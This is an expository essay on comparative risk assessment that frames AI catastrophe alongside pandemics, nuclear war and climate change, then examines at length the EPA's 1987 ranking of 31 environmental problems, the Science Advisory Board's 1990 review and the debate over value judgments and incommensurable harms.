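# Ranking AI catastrophe against pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

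## What it takes to put different risks on one scale

Comparative risk assessment ranks hazards by the risk they pose, to help set priorities. Governments began using it in the 1980s for environmental problems such as radon and toxic waste. Researchers and officials have since tried something similar for threats to civilisation: nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

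One prominent attempt to place AI among the older threats is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and leading academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement puts the three risks in one class but does not specify which is largest, or by how much.

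Publicity for the statement was less careful than its wording. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's article was titled *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. Both headlines assert that the two risks are about the same size, a claim nobody had signed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the statement's signatories as a reason to take the warnings seriously. That is a fair use of the statement, because a signature is some evidence that an expert thinks AI belongs on the list of risks. It is almost no evidence of where on the list the expert would put it.

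Governments and charitable funders have a practical reason to rank risks rather than just list them. Money, staff and legislative time are limited, and an agency that cannot act on every problem at once has to begin somewhere. *Comparative Risk Assessment in New York*, a 1996 column in the New York Law Journal, gives this as its first argument for the practice and adds that practitioners usually convert everything into lives saved. Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, also lists building political consensus and educating officials and citizens as purposes. He warns that a ranking of risks is only a stand-in when the purpose is to allocate resources. A budget office needs to know how much risk the next dollar would remove, and the smallest risk on a list may be the cheapest to reduce. Ranking the risks themselves takes far less information, and it works well enough where the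 large risks are also the ones that money reduces fastest.

### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

A hazard is a thing or process that can cause harm, such as radon, a virus or a misaligned AI system. Risk combines the harm a hazard may do with how likely that harm is. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrate the difference in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* with the example of an ocean, a hazard that is much riskier to cross in a rowboat than on the liner Queen Elizabeth. Because risk depends on safeguards, an estimate of it always assumes something about the safeguards in place. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, reports that some researchers on global threats want to go further and divide risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and the response.

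Any ranking also depends heavily on the endpoint and the expected loss. The endpoint is the kind of harm being counted, such as cancer deaths, damage to ecosystems or human extinction. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected loss of 100 deaths.

The largest endpoints have less settled definitions. A global catastrophe is an event that gravely harms civilisation worldwide. Forecasters need an outcome they can score, so their studies use a stricter test, the death of more than 10% of humanity within a short period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on dangers from AI, also sets the threshold at about 10% of humanity, but it counts people affected rather than deaths and requires that recovery remain possible, so mass unemployment across several continents could qualify even if nobody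 died.

Many researchers define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. This includes outcomes that people survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. The U.S. Code (2022) defines "existential risk" more narrowly, as the potential for human extinction. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", so a permanent dictatorship would fall only into this second category under US law.

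AI misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. The system need not be malicious. Rendall and colleagues are most concerned about a highly capable system that harms people as a by-product, for example by consuming resources they need. Grey and Segerie separate misalignment from misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm, and from systemic risks, such as a gradual concentration of power that no single actor planned. The 2023 statement refers to extinction "from AI" by any of these routes, so even a precise estimate of the risk its signatories had in mind would cover more than misalignment.

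### Ranks and quantities

Many published rankings of hazards show only the order of the risks. According to Hammitt, such a ranking requires only two conditions. If nuclear war ranks above pandemics, then pandemics cannot rank above nuclear war, and any third hazard, such as climate change, must rank below nuclear war, above pandemics, or both. Judgments that meet these conditions yield a complete list, but the gap between first and second may be enormous and the gap between second and third trivial. The ranks therefore cannot justify spending twice as much on the first as on the second. Such ratios require a measured quantity, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, and further assumptions.

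Verbal descriptions of risk are even less precise. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) objects to assessments that conclude with terms such as "small" or "bigger than" another risk, because they often mix facts with the assessor's feelings and so give no rational basis for comparison. The same objection applies to describing AI risk as "on par with nuclear war".

Even ranking harms without scoring them can imply a rough exchange rate between them. Hammitt imagines a panel that ranks the loss of 100 million acres of wetland as worse than the extinction of one species of migratory songbird, and the extinction as worse than the loss of 1 million acres. This ranking implies that losing the species is as bad as losing somewhere between 1 million and 100 million acres, whether or not anyone on the panel thought in those terms. Some critics deny that every pair of harms has such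 an exchange rate, an objection called incommensurability.

### Four choices behind every ranking

Anyone who ranks hazards has to decide which hazards to list, which harms to count, what period to cover, and how to combine probability with severity. Each decision can change the ranking, and none can be made on scientific grounds alone.

To rank risks, one must first divide them into categories, and these have no natural boundaries. In Hammitt's example, air pollution might rank high as a single entry, but if it is split into ozone, carbon monoxide, particulates and other pollutants, some rank high and others low. If particulates are then split by size, the small ones probably rank above the large. The US National Academies raise the same difficulty with chlorine chemistry, where an assessor may consider a narrow class such as dioxins or the thousands of compounds called organochlorines.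 AI also overlaps with other hazards on the list. If a terrorist releases a virus designed with the help of an AI system, the deaths could be counted under pandemics, AI, or both.

A list of scenarios can also be too short. Critics of an American study of reactor accidents complained that no finite list could cover the infinitely many ways things can go wrong. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding an "other" category for everything nobody had thought of. They proposed estimating its probability from the number of years reactors had operated without such an accident. This works well for reactors with a long operating record. It helps much less with a new technology, because a few years without an accident are weak evidence about what a more powerful version will do.

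Choosing how to measure harm is difficult even when the endpoint is death, as the psychologist Slovic shows in *The Risk Game*. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by accidental deaths per employee. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal will prefer the first measure, and a union leader the second. Counting lost years of life instead of deaths gives more weight to the deaths of the young. Slovic concludes that whoever controls the definition of risk controls which solution looks rational. That is a strong conclusion, though his coal figures support it for one industry.

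Analysts often can't estimate the harm people care about, so they substitute something they can project. Hammitt gives the example of the ozone layer. The real concerns were skin cancer, eye damage and harm to wildlife, but from 1974 analysts tracked a global average of ozone loss instead. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole then showed that their models did not adequately explain global ozone patterns, and that losses varied far more by place and season than scientists had believed. The average was harder to predict and less relevant than it had seemed, so analysts switched to the concentrations of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere.

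The endpoint for global threats includes a threshold, and which hazards can reach it depends on how high it is set. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes a US government assessment that there is no accepted definition of a global health catastrophe from climate change. One report set the threshold at 25% of the population, or about 2 billion people, while the forecasters' 10% threshold is about 800 million. An event that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe under the forecasters' threshold but fall well short of the report's.

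Ranking risks requires choosing two time periods. The first limits when the event may happen. Hammitt notes that it can be as short as an agency's next budget year or as long as the sustainable development of the biosphere, and a hazard that cannot happen for 30 years does not belong in a ten-year ranking, however severe it is. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within five years and someone who expects them in fifty will therefore disagree far more about a ten-year ranking than about a hundred-year one. The second period limits which losses from the event count. Extinction would mean about 8 billion deaths if only people alive at the time count, plus the loss of all later generations if the period extends to them.

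Expected loss is the usual method, though risk analysts have long distrusted it. It multiplies each scenario's probability by its damage and adds up the results. Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products match. They define risk as the full list of triplets (s, p, x), where s is what can go wrong, p is how likely it is, and x is how bad it would be. Reducing that list to one number hides how the damage is distributed across likely and unlikely scenarios. Paté-Cornell likewise finds the product "simple but insufficient", since a cautious decision maker gives extreme outcomes more weight than the average does.

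Comparing risks by expected deaths can miss differences that matter to planners, as an example from Hammitt shows. In one town, each of 1,000 residents faces an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of death. In another, two residents each face a one-in-two chance and the other 998 face none. Expected deaths are one in both towns, but the chance that more than two people die is about 8% in the first and zero in the second. A planner who dreads large death tolls therefore prefers the second town, while one who cares about fairness prefers the first because everyone there faces the same risk.

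### Two invented hazards

Suppose that over the coming century hazard A has a 50% chance of killing 1 million people, and hazard B has a 0.01% chance of killing all 8 billion.

| Measure | Hazard A | Hazard B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 50% | 0.01% | A |
| Expected loss (deaths) | 500,000 | 800,000 | B |
| Probability of human extinction | 0 | 0.01% | B |

Every figure in the table is exact, yet two people who accept them all can still disagree about which hazard ranks first. An emergency planner who wants to know what will probably happen has good reason to start with A, because B will almost certainly never occur. Someone whose concern is the survival of the species can ignore A. Kaplan and Garrick would plot, for each possible death toll, the probability of at least that many deaths. A's line stays at 50% up to 1 million deaths and then drops to zero,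 while B's stays at 0.01% up to 8 billion. Kaplan and Garrick argue that when two lines cross, as these do, the risks are plainly different but neither is simply bigger.

The ranking also depends on how risks are divided into categories. Suppose B consists of two separate routes to extinction, each with half the probability. If they are listed separately, each has an expected loss of 400,000 deaths, and A moves from second place to first even though the risks have not changed. The choice of period can also change the ranking. If B cannot happen before the second half of the century, a fifty-year ranking puts A first on probability and on expected loss, and both have zero probability of causing extinction.

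So far we have assumed we know B's probability exactly, which is unrealistic for a hazard that has never occurred. Suppose instead that the evidence supports only a range, from 0.001% to 1%.

| Probability of B | Expected loss from B (deaths) | Ranks first on expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 80,000 | A |
| 0.00625% | 500,000 | Tie |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | B |
| 0.1% | 8 million | B |
| 1% | 80 million | B |

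B's expected loss is less than a sixth of A's at the bottom of the range and 160 times A's at the top. The two are equal when B's probability is 0.00625%, or one in 16,000, and few people could credibly say whether an unprecedented event is more or less likely than that. Because expected loss is calculated by multiplying by the probability, B's rank on that measure depends on which value in the range is used. The other two measures give the same ranking throughout the range, since A is always the more probable event and only B can cause extinction.

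One option is to average over the range, but the result depends on the method. If every probability between 0.001% and 1% is equally plausible, the mean is about 0.5%, and B's expected loss is roughly 40 million deaths. If instead each tenfold step is equally plausible, so that B is as likely to lie between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 0.1% and 1%, the mean falls to about 0.14% and the expected loss to roughly 12 million. B outranks A either way, because the top of the range contributes most to both averages. The ranking therefore rests mainly on the claim that the probability might be as high as 1%, which looks like the least likely part of the estimate.

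Kaplan and Garrick treat the same problem more systematically. They use "frequency" for how often something happens in repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they calibrate against a lottery. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a basket of 1,000. This lets them assign a probability to a one-off event that has no track record. When the frequency itself is uncertain, they spread degrees of belief over its possible values and draw a family of curves instead of one. They concede that a family of curves can be reduced to a single number for ranking, but with "a great loss of information".

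They also maintained that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same curves. That is a reasonable hope for a turbine with years of operating data, but it is doubtful for hazards like B. The philosopher Toby Ord and several groups of forecasters have since published probabilities for AI, nuclear war and pandemics that can be used to check the claim.

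## The US Environmental Protection Agency's ranking of 31 problems in 1987

In February 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its first comparison of risks across all its programmes. The study, *Unfinished Business*, ranked 31 environmental problems, from radon in houses to global warming. Lee Thomas, who ran the agency, had commissioned it nearly a year earlier.

When the agency opened in 1970, the worst pollution was easy to see, such as soot from smokestacks and raw sewage in rivers. By the mid-1980s regulation had reduced much of it, and the remaining problems were harder to compare. In an interview for EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Thomas said that the last 5% of pollution control is usually the hardest and most expensive, so the agency needed to know whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection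 Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987), Morgenstern, who directed the EPA office that published the study, describes nine major statutes that together required more than the agency could do and gave no guidance on which requirements to drop.

About 75 of the agency's managers and experts worked on the comparison for nine months. They divided the field into 31 problems that roughly matched existing programmes and laws, then split into four work groups: cancer, other health effects, ecological effects, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials and loss of visibility. Each group assessed all 31 problems for its own kind of harm.

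To keep the work manageable, the staff ignored how easily anyone could reduce each risk, what benefits came with it, whether people took it voluntarily, and whether EPA had legal authority to act. The list therefore included workplace chemicals and consumer products, which are mainly the responsibility of other agencies. Morgenstern adds that ignoring how easily the risks could be reduced made the project less threatening to the participants. They came from the programmes they were ranking, and they had less reason to defend their own programmes because the list did not translate directly into budgets.

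### From doses to cancer cases

The cancer group could use cancer cases as a common unit, because analysts generally treat one case as equivalent to another and add them up. The group did no new research. It used data sheets that the agency's programme offices filled in from existing risk assessments, which the offices had made mainly to choose between possible regulations.

Analysts estimated the harm from a chemical by starting with its potency, the extra lifetime cancer risk from a constant dose. For most chemicals, the only evidence came from animals given high doses. The analysts converted doses between species roughly by body surface area. They assumed that humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive species tested and that risk at low doses is proportional to the dose. EPA described the result as a plausible upper limit, not necessarily a realistic prediction.

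They then estimated how many people breathed or swallowed how much of the chemical, using measurements or models of how pollution spreads. For air pollutants, the final calculation was:

annual cases = potency × (concentration × people exposed, summed over all locations) ÷ 70

The 70 is the assumed lifespan in years. For benzene, the agency's potency figure was 8.3 extra cancers per million people for each microgram per cubic metre of air, breathed over a lifetime. If 10 million people breathed air containing one microgram per cubic metre, the formula would give 83 cases over their lifetimes, or about 1.2 a year.

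The evidence on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from soil into houses, was some of the best. Analysts had measurements from homes across the country and could use studies of uranium miners instead of laboratory animals. They estimated that each unit of exposure raised a miner's chance of lung cancer by 1% to 4%. For the general public, who breathe less heavily than miners at work, they lowered the range to between 0.6% and 2.4%. This gave an estimate of 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year.

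The figure for pesticide residues on food depends on a longer chain of assumptions. Farmers could use about 600 active ingredients. About 200 had gone through adequate animal tests, and about 60 of those looked capable of causing cancer, so staff assumed that up to a third of the 600, or 200 chemicals, might do so. They had risk estimates for seven of these. If food carried the maximum legal residue, the seven would cause an average of 100,000 cancers each over a lifetime. Data on a few pesticides suggested that people ate about one-fiftieth of that amount, which cut the average to 2,000 cancers per chemical, or roughly 30 a year. Multiplying 30 by 200 chemicals gave 6,000 cases a year. The last step assumes that the other 193 chemicals were on average as dangerous as the seven, which nobody had the data to check.

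The group used such estimates as a starting point, but its ranking often departed from them.

| Problem | Estimated US cancer cases a year | What the estimate covered | Cancer rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker exposure to chemicals | About 250 | 4 of more than 20,000 substances | 1 (tied) |
| Indoor radon | 5,000–20,000 | Radon and its decay products | 1 (tied) |
| Pesticide residues on food | About 6,000 | 7 chemicals, scaled up to 200 | 3 |
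| Other indoor air pollution | 3,500–6,500 | Tobacco smoke and 6 organic chemicals | 4 (tied) |
| Consumer products | 100–135 | 4 of about 10,000 substances | 4 (tied) |
| Hazardous air pollutants | About 2,000 | 20 substances or groups of substances | 6 |
| Ozone depletion | 10,000 extra deaths a year by 2100 | Projected skin cancers | 7 |
| Inactive hazardous waste sites | Just over 1,000 | 6 chemicals, scaled up from 35 sites | 8 |
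| Drinking water | 400–1,000 | 23 substances | 9 |

Worker exposure tied with radon for first place, although its estimate was at least 20 times lower. The group's reason was that the estimate left out nearly all the substances workers might encounter. This argument is stronger than it first appears, because the missing substances would need to average only about one case each every four years to bring the total up to 5,000, the bottom of the radon range, whereas the four known ones averaged more than 60 cases a year each. But EPA does not give this calculation and attributes the tie simply to the group's consensus.

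Although uncertainty had raised the rank of workplace chemicals, it lowered that of ozone depletion. The projected deaths would have put ozone depletion near the top, but the group placed it seventh because its members had so little confidence in the projection. The difference may be justified, since workers were already handling untested chemicals, while the ozone forecast depended on more than a century of future emissions. However, the group set out no general rule for treating uncertainty, and admitted that it was unclear how uneven confidence in the data had biased the ranking.

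Differences in method also affected the order. Inactive waste sites harm people mainly by contaminating their drinking water, yet the group ranked them above drinking water. For drinking water, it counted contaminants that surveys had detected in public supplies. For waste sites, it extrapolated to about 25,000 sites from reports on 35, chosen only because the reports were easy to obtain. Vinyl chloride alone accounted for more than half of the resulting total. EPA concluded that the assumptions "cast great doubt on the reliability of the numbers presented".

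Hammitt's warning about how to divide air pollution also applied to this ranking. The six common outdoor pollutants that EPA regulates together, including ozone and particulates, ranked 22nd for cancer because the group had counted carcinogenic particles and vapours under hazardous air pollutants, which ranked sixth. If it had counted them with the common pollutants, those would have ranked considerably higher.

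Because the group ranked by total cases, it also placed some very dangerous jobs fairly low. For farm workers who applied pesticides, analysts often calculated a lifetime cancer risk as high as one in ten. But there were so few of these workers that analysts estimated only 100 cases a year, and the problem ranked tenth.

Several members were uneasy about numbering the problems because neighbouring ranks might not reflect a real difference. The group compromised by keeping the numbers and also sorting the problems into five broad categories. The EPA acknowledged that the ranking "cannot be defended purely on scientific grounds" and that a group with different members might have reached somewhat different conclusions.

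### Scoring the other health effects

Health effects other than cancer have no common unit. They range from mottled teeth to fatal poisoning, and the same chemical can cause different effects at different doses. The non-cancer group, which reported in a separate volume of *Unfinished Business*, had to devise its own method.

For most problems, programme offices chose representative chemicals, usually three to six. The group then scored each chemical on severity, number of people exposed and potency. A subcommittee of health scientists rated the severity of more than 100 health effects by how far each threatened a person's survival. To score potency, the group divided the dose people received by the reference dose, which EPA considers safe, so a higher ratio meant harm was more likely.

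The reasoning follows the cancer formula. Exposure multiplied by potency gives the number of cases, and severity makes unlike cases comparable. The ratio is the weakest part because it measures how far a dose exceeds the safe level, but not how quickly harm increases beyond that level. At ten times the safe dose, one chemical might irritate a few people's lungs and another might poison thousands. The group recognised that chemicals probably differ substantially in this way, but had no data to correct for the differences.

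The group combined the scores in several ways, compared the resulting rankings, and wrote its own ranking to agree with most of them. It rated nine problems high, nine medium and seven low, left six unranked, and chose not to rank problems within a category. It believed risk differed by a factor of about 100 or more from one category to the next.

The group relied on judgment at every stage. Programme offices supplied data sheets for only 22 of the 31 problems. Where data were missing, members scored a problem as a whole, and they rated hazardous waste sites low without using data on any particular chemical. The group used three pesticides to represent perhaps 160 that might pose a problem in food, though it thought the three accounted for less than 3% of the risk. Pesticide residues, worker exposure, consumer products and hazardous air pollutants came out high or medium depending on how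 the group scaled up from single chemicals. It rated all four high, partly because it had studied only a small part of each. For radon, modelling suggested about 200 cases a year of serious genetic damage and birth defects, enough for a high rating, but the group lowered it to medium because the estimate was uncertain and the effects were closely related to cancer.

The group called its methods "rough and probably non-replicable" and warned that the rankings would not withstand rigorous scientific peer review, but it was reasonably confident that the differences between categories were real. That confidence is easiest to accept for accidental releases of toxic chemicals, where records of deaths and injuries supported the high rating. A hundredfold difference is much harder to accept for problems of which the group had examined less than 3%. EPA's next administrator, William Reilly, asked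 outside scientists to review the study, which led to the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990). Several states later did their own rankings.

### Four lists instead of one

The staff never merged the four rankings. Morgenstern points out that even within a single list, nobody had settled whether a low risk of birth defects in future generations matters more than a higher rate of stomach illness today, or whether dead fish in rivers matter more than breeding failures in birds. A combined list would also have required weighing cancer, lost habitat and dollars of damage against one another. That is a choice about values, and the staff's technical expertise gave them no special authority to make it.

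No problem ranked high on all four lists, and none ranked low on all four.

| Problem | Cancer | Other health effects | Ecological and welfare effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | 1st (tied) | Medium | Low |
| Worker exposure to chemicals | 1st (tied) | High | Low |
| Inactive hazardous waste sites | 8th | Low | Medium or low |
| Mining waste | 18th | Low | High |
| Global warming | No risk identified | Unranked | High |

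A ranking based only on health would have left out global warming, because the cancer group knew of no way it would cause cancer and the non-cancer group considered it mostly an ecological problem. Workplace chemicals would also have been left out if the ranking had been based only on ecology.

The staff refused to combine the lists, but summaries of the study partly did so. EPA Journal printed a group of problems under the heading "Overall High/Medium Risk", and Morgenstern described the same problems as high on three of the four lists or at least medium on all of them. This criterion gives the lists equal weight, so cancer counts as much as damage to buildings. The summaries also lost detail. Morgenstern names radon among the problems that were high for both cancer and non-cancer health risk, although the non-cancer group rated it medium. He describes inactive waste sites as consistently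 medium or low, although the cancer group placed them eighth, above drinking water.

### The public's list and the agency's budget

In EPA Journal, Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared the staff rankings with polls from 1984 to 1986. The Roper Organization, a polling company, had asked Americans about 15 environmental risks. Chemical waste disposal came first, followed by water pollution and accidents at chemical plants. Indoor air pollution came 10th, chemicals in consumer products 11th and the greenhouse effect last. The staff had ranked indoor air pollution and consumer products high for health and global warming high for ecological and welfare effects, but considered hazardous waste a medium or low risk. Radon was not a separate item in the polls, so they show low concern about indoor air in general but do not measure concern about radon specifically.

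Part of the gap came from lack of information. The experts needed months to assemble their data, and some of the results surprised all of them. Allen also cites research showing that people tend to overestimate dramatic, well-publicised causes of death and underestimate familiar ones that kill people one at a time. He thought people worried little about global warming partly because it was unfamiliar, its causes were many and diffuse, and its consequences were distant. He expected concern to rise as people learned more.

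The public's concern about hazardous waste is harder to attribute to ignorance. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 36% knew of toxic waste problems in their own community, and only 16% thought any was close enough to threaten their health. Most people who worried about waste evidently did not believe they were in personal danger. The staff knew about the public concern and rechecked their rankings of waste sites, but kept them low because relatively few people lived close enough to be harmed directly.

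Allen acknowledges that the two groups were answering different questions. The staff estimated total harm across the country and deliberately ignored whether a risk was familiar, voluntary or under a person's control. But an identifiable company imposes a leaking waste dump on its neighbours, who get no obvious benefit from it, and the dump may pollute groundwater for a very long time. Someone who cares about these things can accept every number in the staff's tables and still rank waste first. The gap between the two lists is therefore poor evidence of how much the public misunderstood. Thomas said in his interview that the agency had to explain risks better and also keep these qualities in mind when designing its programmes.

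EPA's own priorities were closer to the polls than to the staff rankings. Morgenstern lists indoor air pollution, radon, ozone depletion, global warming, pesticides, accidental releases, consumer products and worker exposure as areas of relatively high risk and low effort. EPA put a great deal of effort into active and abandoned hazardous waste sites, underground storage tanks and municipal waste sites, which posed medium or low risk. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, attributed part of this mismatch to the law. It found that EPA had little room to set priorities by risk across the whole agency because its powers came from about a dozen statutes with differing philosophies and standards.

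### Remaining risk and risk without controls

The mismatch did not prove that the agency was spending its money badly, because the staff had assessed the risk that remained in 1987 with existing controls in place. A problem can rank low on that measure because a programme is working. Suppose two problems each cause 100 cases of illness a year under existing programmes, but without controls the first would cause 10,000 and the second 110. The two would rank equally by remaining risk, yet closing the first programme would add 9,900 cases a year and closing the second would add 10.

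The non-cancer group said it could suggest where to add resources but not where to withdraw them, because it had not estimated what risks would exist without the programmes. The study is therefore less useful to an agency with a fixed budget, which has to cut one programme to expand another.

Morgenstern thought the caveat applied to some problems more than others. Pollution of rivers and lakes by industry and cities looked like a relatively low risk because EPA had put so much effort into controlling it, and relaxing that effort might bring the risk back. By contrast, he wrote that current risks from hazardous and solid waste appeared low even though the agency had not devoted large amounts of effort to them in the past, so successful regulation could not easily explain the low ranking.

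Morgenstern suspected that EPA should shift resources towards the neglected high-risk problems, though he acknowledged that the agency had not done the analysis needed to confirm this. He argued that a programme's first measures are usually its most cost-effective, so a dollar spent on indoor air pollution, where the agency had hardly begun, would probably achieve more than another dollar spent on waste sites. The argument is plausible for the inexpensive first steps he had in mind, such as research, public education and drafting legislation. It is less convincing for regulation, since EPA can order a factory to install a filter much more easily than it can change the air in millions of private homes.

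## The dispute over ranking environmental problems by risk

EPA's Science Advisory Board formed a 39-member committee to review the 1987 rankings for William Reilly. The committee's members came from universities, state governments, companies such as General Motors and Union Carbide, and groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund. The board published the committee's report, *Reducing Risk*, in September 1990. The board recommended that EPA focus its efforts where they could reduce risk the most, let risk guide its budget, and take risks to ecosystems as seriously as risks to human health.

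Reilly campaigned for these ideas. In EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991), he wrote that risk could serve as a common denominator for telling "the environmental equivalents of heart attacks from indigestion". Critics answered him in the same issue, and in 1992 the law professor Donald Hornstein attacked comparative risk assessment at length in *Reclaiming Environmental Law*. That November, Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, brought both camps to a three-day conference in Annapolis, Maryland. Two of its researchers, Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding, edited the papers as *Worst Things First?* (1994). The participants broadly agreed that there were several legitimate ways to set environmental priorities, but disagreed about whether they were compatible.

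Hornstein distinguished a "hard" version of the practice from a "soft" one. In the hard version, analysts put a money value on every cost and benefit and base the decision on the total. In the soft version, they compare risks to inform a decision that also depends on other things. The board's version was soft, since it wrote that scientific understanding should not be the only basis for environmental policy. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), thought Hornstein had still conflated the complaint that current methods had correctable flaws with the complaint that comparing risks is the wrong way to make decisions. Most of the objections in the dispute combine both complaints.

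### The board's own doubts

Reilly had asked the board for one combined ranking of health risks and another of ecological and welfare risks, as far as the evidence allowed, but it produced neither. Its ecology and welfare subcommittee sorted problems into high, medium and low groups without ranking them within each group. It put habitat destruction, loss of species, ozone depletion and climate change in the high group, and oil spills and groundwater pollution in the low group.

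The health subcommittee doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately, because so little was known about people's exposure and about long-term toxicity. It named only four problems where the evidence firmly supported a high rating: outdoor air pollution, indoor air pollution, chemicals at work and contaminated drinking water. It left out pesticide residues on food, third in the 1987 cancer ranking, because the data were weaker.

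The board also criticised the list of 31 problems. EPA's staff had compared pollutants with sources of pollution, such as mining waste, and with groups of exposed people, such as workers. Because the list followed existing programmes and laws, it also omitted habitat destruction and species loss, two of the four problems that the board grouped as high ecological risks. EPA could have corrected that omission by improving the list, but not by scoring the problems more carefully.

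The 1987 cancer group had ranked ozone depletion lower because the risk was uncertain. The board argued instead that some widespread, long-lasting problems deserve a high ranking even when the data are incomplete, and it compared early action to an insurance premium. In April 1991 a NASA study found that the ozone layer over the United States had thinned by almost 5% since 1978, nearly twice the previous estimate. EPA then raised its forecast of extra American deaths from skin cancer 21-fold, to 200,000 over 50 years. Reilly gave the margin of error as plus or minus 25%, which looks far too narrow for a figure that had just changed so much. The episode fits the board's argument, though an uncertain forecast can also turn out to be too high.

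Warner North, a risk consultant, warned in EPA Journal against comparing different kinds of numbers, such as EPA's upper-limit cancer figures and estimates of highway deaths. The true risk behind an upper-limit figure could be zero, whereas the highway estimates come from extensive records.

Paul Deisler, a retired Shell official who had served on the board's committee, answered the complaints about data by comparing a ranking to a weather report. Both give interim guidance that people revise as they learn more. Problems that nobody can yet rank show where research is most needed. This is a good answer to gaps in the evidence, but several of the critics' objections would remain even with perfect evidence.

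### Value judgments

Critics argued that deciding which harms to count, and how heavily, is an ethical choice that a ranking presents as science. Jonathan Lash, who co-chaired the board's committee, made the underlying point himself when he wrote that risk means nothing until someone decides "what risk of what harm to what values" to consider. He and the board both raised questions that no experiment can answer. Lash asked whether future lives matter less than present ones, and the board asked whether a risk to infants is worse than a risk to old people, and whether cancer is worse than damage to reproduction.

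The board's ecological ranking depended heavily on this kind of choice. Its four high-risk problems all cover large areas and would take a long time to reverse. Oil spills ranked low mainly because ecosystems usually recover from them. It is reasonable to care more about lasting damage, but someone who cares most about the number of animals killed, or about one particular coast, could accept all of the board's science and still rank oil spills higher.

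Defenders of ranking agreed that it involved values but argued that this was no reason to stop. The board wrote that subjective values always would, and should, influence a ranking. Lash thought comparative risk assessment had the advantage of making people state their values openly. J. Roy Rowland, a Democratic congressman from Georgia, argued that risk analysis cannot replace moral values but can inform choices that respond to them.

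Shifrin added in *Not by Risk Alone* (1992) that any method of setting priorities, including EPA's existing one, involves comparing values. The agency's research budget came from scattered sections of separate laws and from individual items added over the years. No one ever compared all the competing programmes. Congress and the White House were still making value judgments through this process, but they did not have to explain them.

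This answers the charge that rankings disguise values, provided the people making them state those values, but it does not settle who should choose the values. A better procedure could give that choice to citizens or elected officials, though someone would still have to make it.

### Deaths against ecosystems

Other critics argued that the harms on such a list could not be measured on a single scale. Frank Mirer, a toxicologist with the United Auto Workers union, wrote in EPA Journal that science cannot compare risks to ecosystems with risks to health. Lawrie Mott of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said the same of problems as different as toxic chemicals, lost wetlands and global warming.

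Because these harms have no common unit, how problems rank depends on how much weight each kind of harm gets. Suppose problem X causes 100 deaths a year and one unit of ecosystem damage, while problem Y causes 20 deaths and nine units. If a unit of damage counts as much as w deaths, X scores 100 + w and Y scores 20 + 9w. The scores are equal when w is 10, so X ranks first if w is lower and Y ranks first if it is higher.

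| Deaths that one unit of damage counts for | Score of X | Score of Y | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 29 | X |
| 5 | 105 | 65 | X |
| 10 | 110 | 110 | Tie |
| 20 | 120 | 200 | Y |
| 100 | 200 | 920 | Y |

Better measurement would not remove the need to choose w. If ecologists found that Y caused five units of damage instead of nine, the tipping point would move from 10 deaths to 20. The unit also hides trade-offs like the one in Hammitt's example of wetlands and songbirds.

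The standard defence is that agencies cannot avoid the comparison. An agency with money for only one of the two problems has to choose, and if it picks X, it seems to value a unit of damage at fewer than 10 deaths. Gilbert Omenn, dean of a school of public health, saw the difficulty as a reason to develop "equivalences" between the two kinds of harm.

But a choice does not always reveal an exchange rate between two harms. The agency may pick X because the law requires it to, or because it believes that saving lives comes before protecting wetlands, however many wetlands are at stake.

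Analysts can also rank some problems without agreeing on w. They can publish the tipping point and check whether the values people choose for w fall on both sides of it. If everyone they consult puts w between 1 and 5, X ranks first for all of them. Some comparisons need no weight. For example, a third problem that caused 10 deaths and half a unit of damage would rank below both X and Y whatever w was.

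The lack of a common measure for different kinds of harm is a serious objection to a single complete list, but a weaker one to comparing risks in general. The board kept its health and ecological lists separate. It also reported that there was still no easy way to combine cancer with other illnesses, so the problem arises even within human health.

### Expert and lay judgment

Many defenders of ranking assumed that experts see risks more accurately than the public does. Reilly, for example, wanted rational risk assessment to become "a part of every citizen's common sense". The best-known evidence on the gap between experts and the public came from psychometric studies, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on numerical scales and then look for what explains the ratings.

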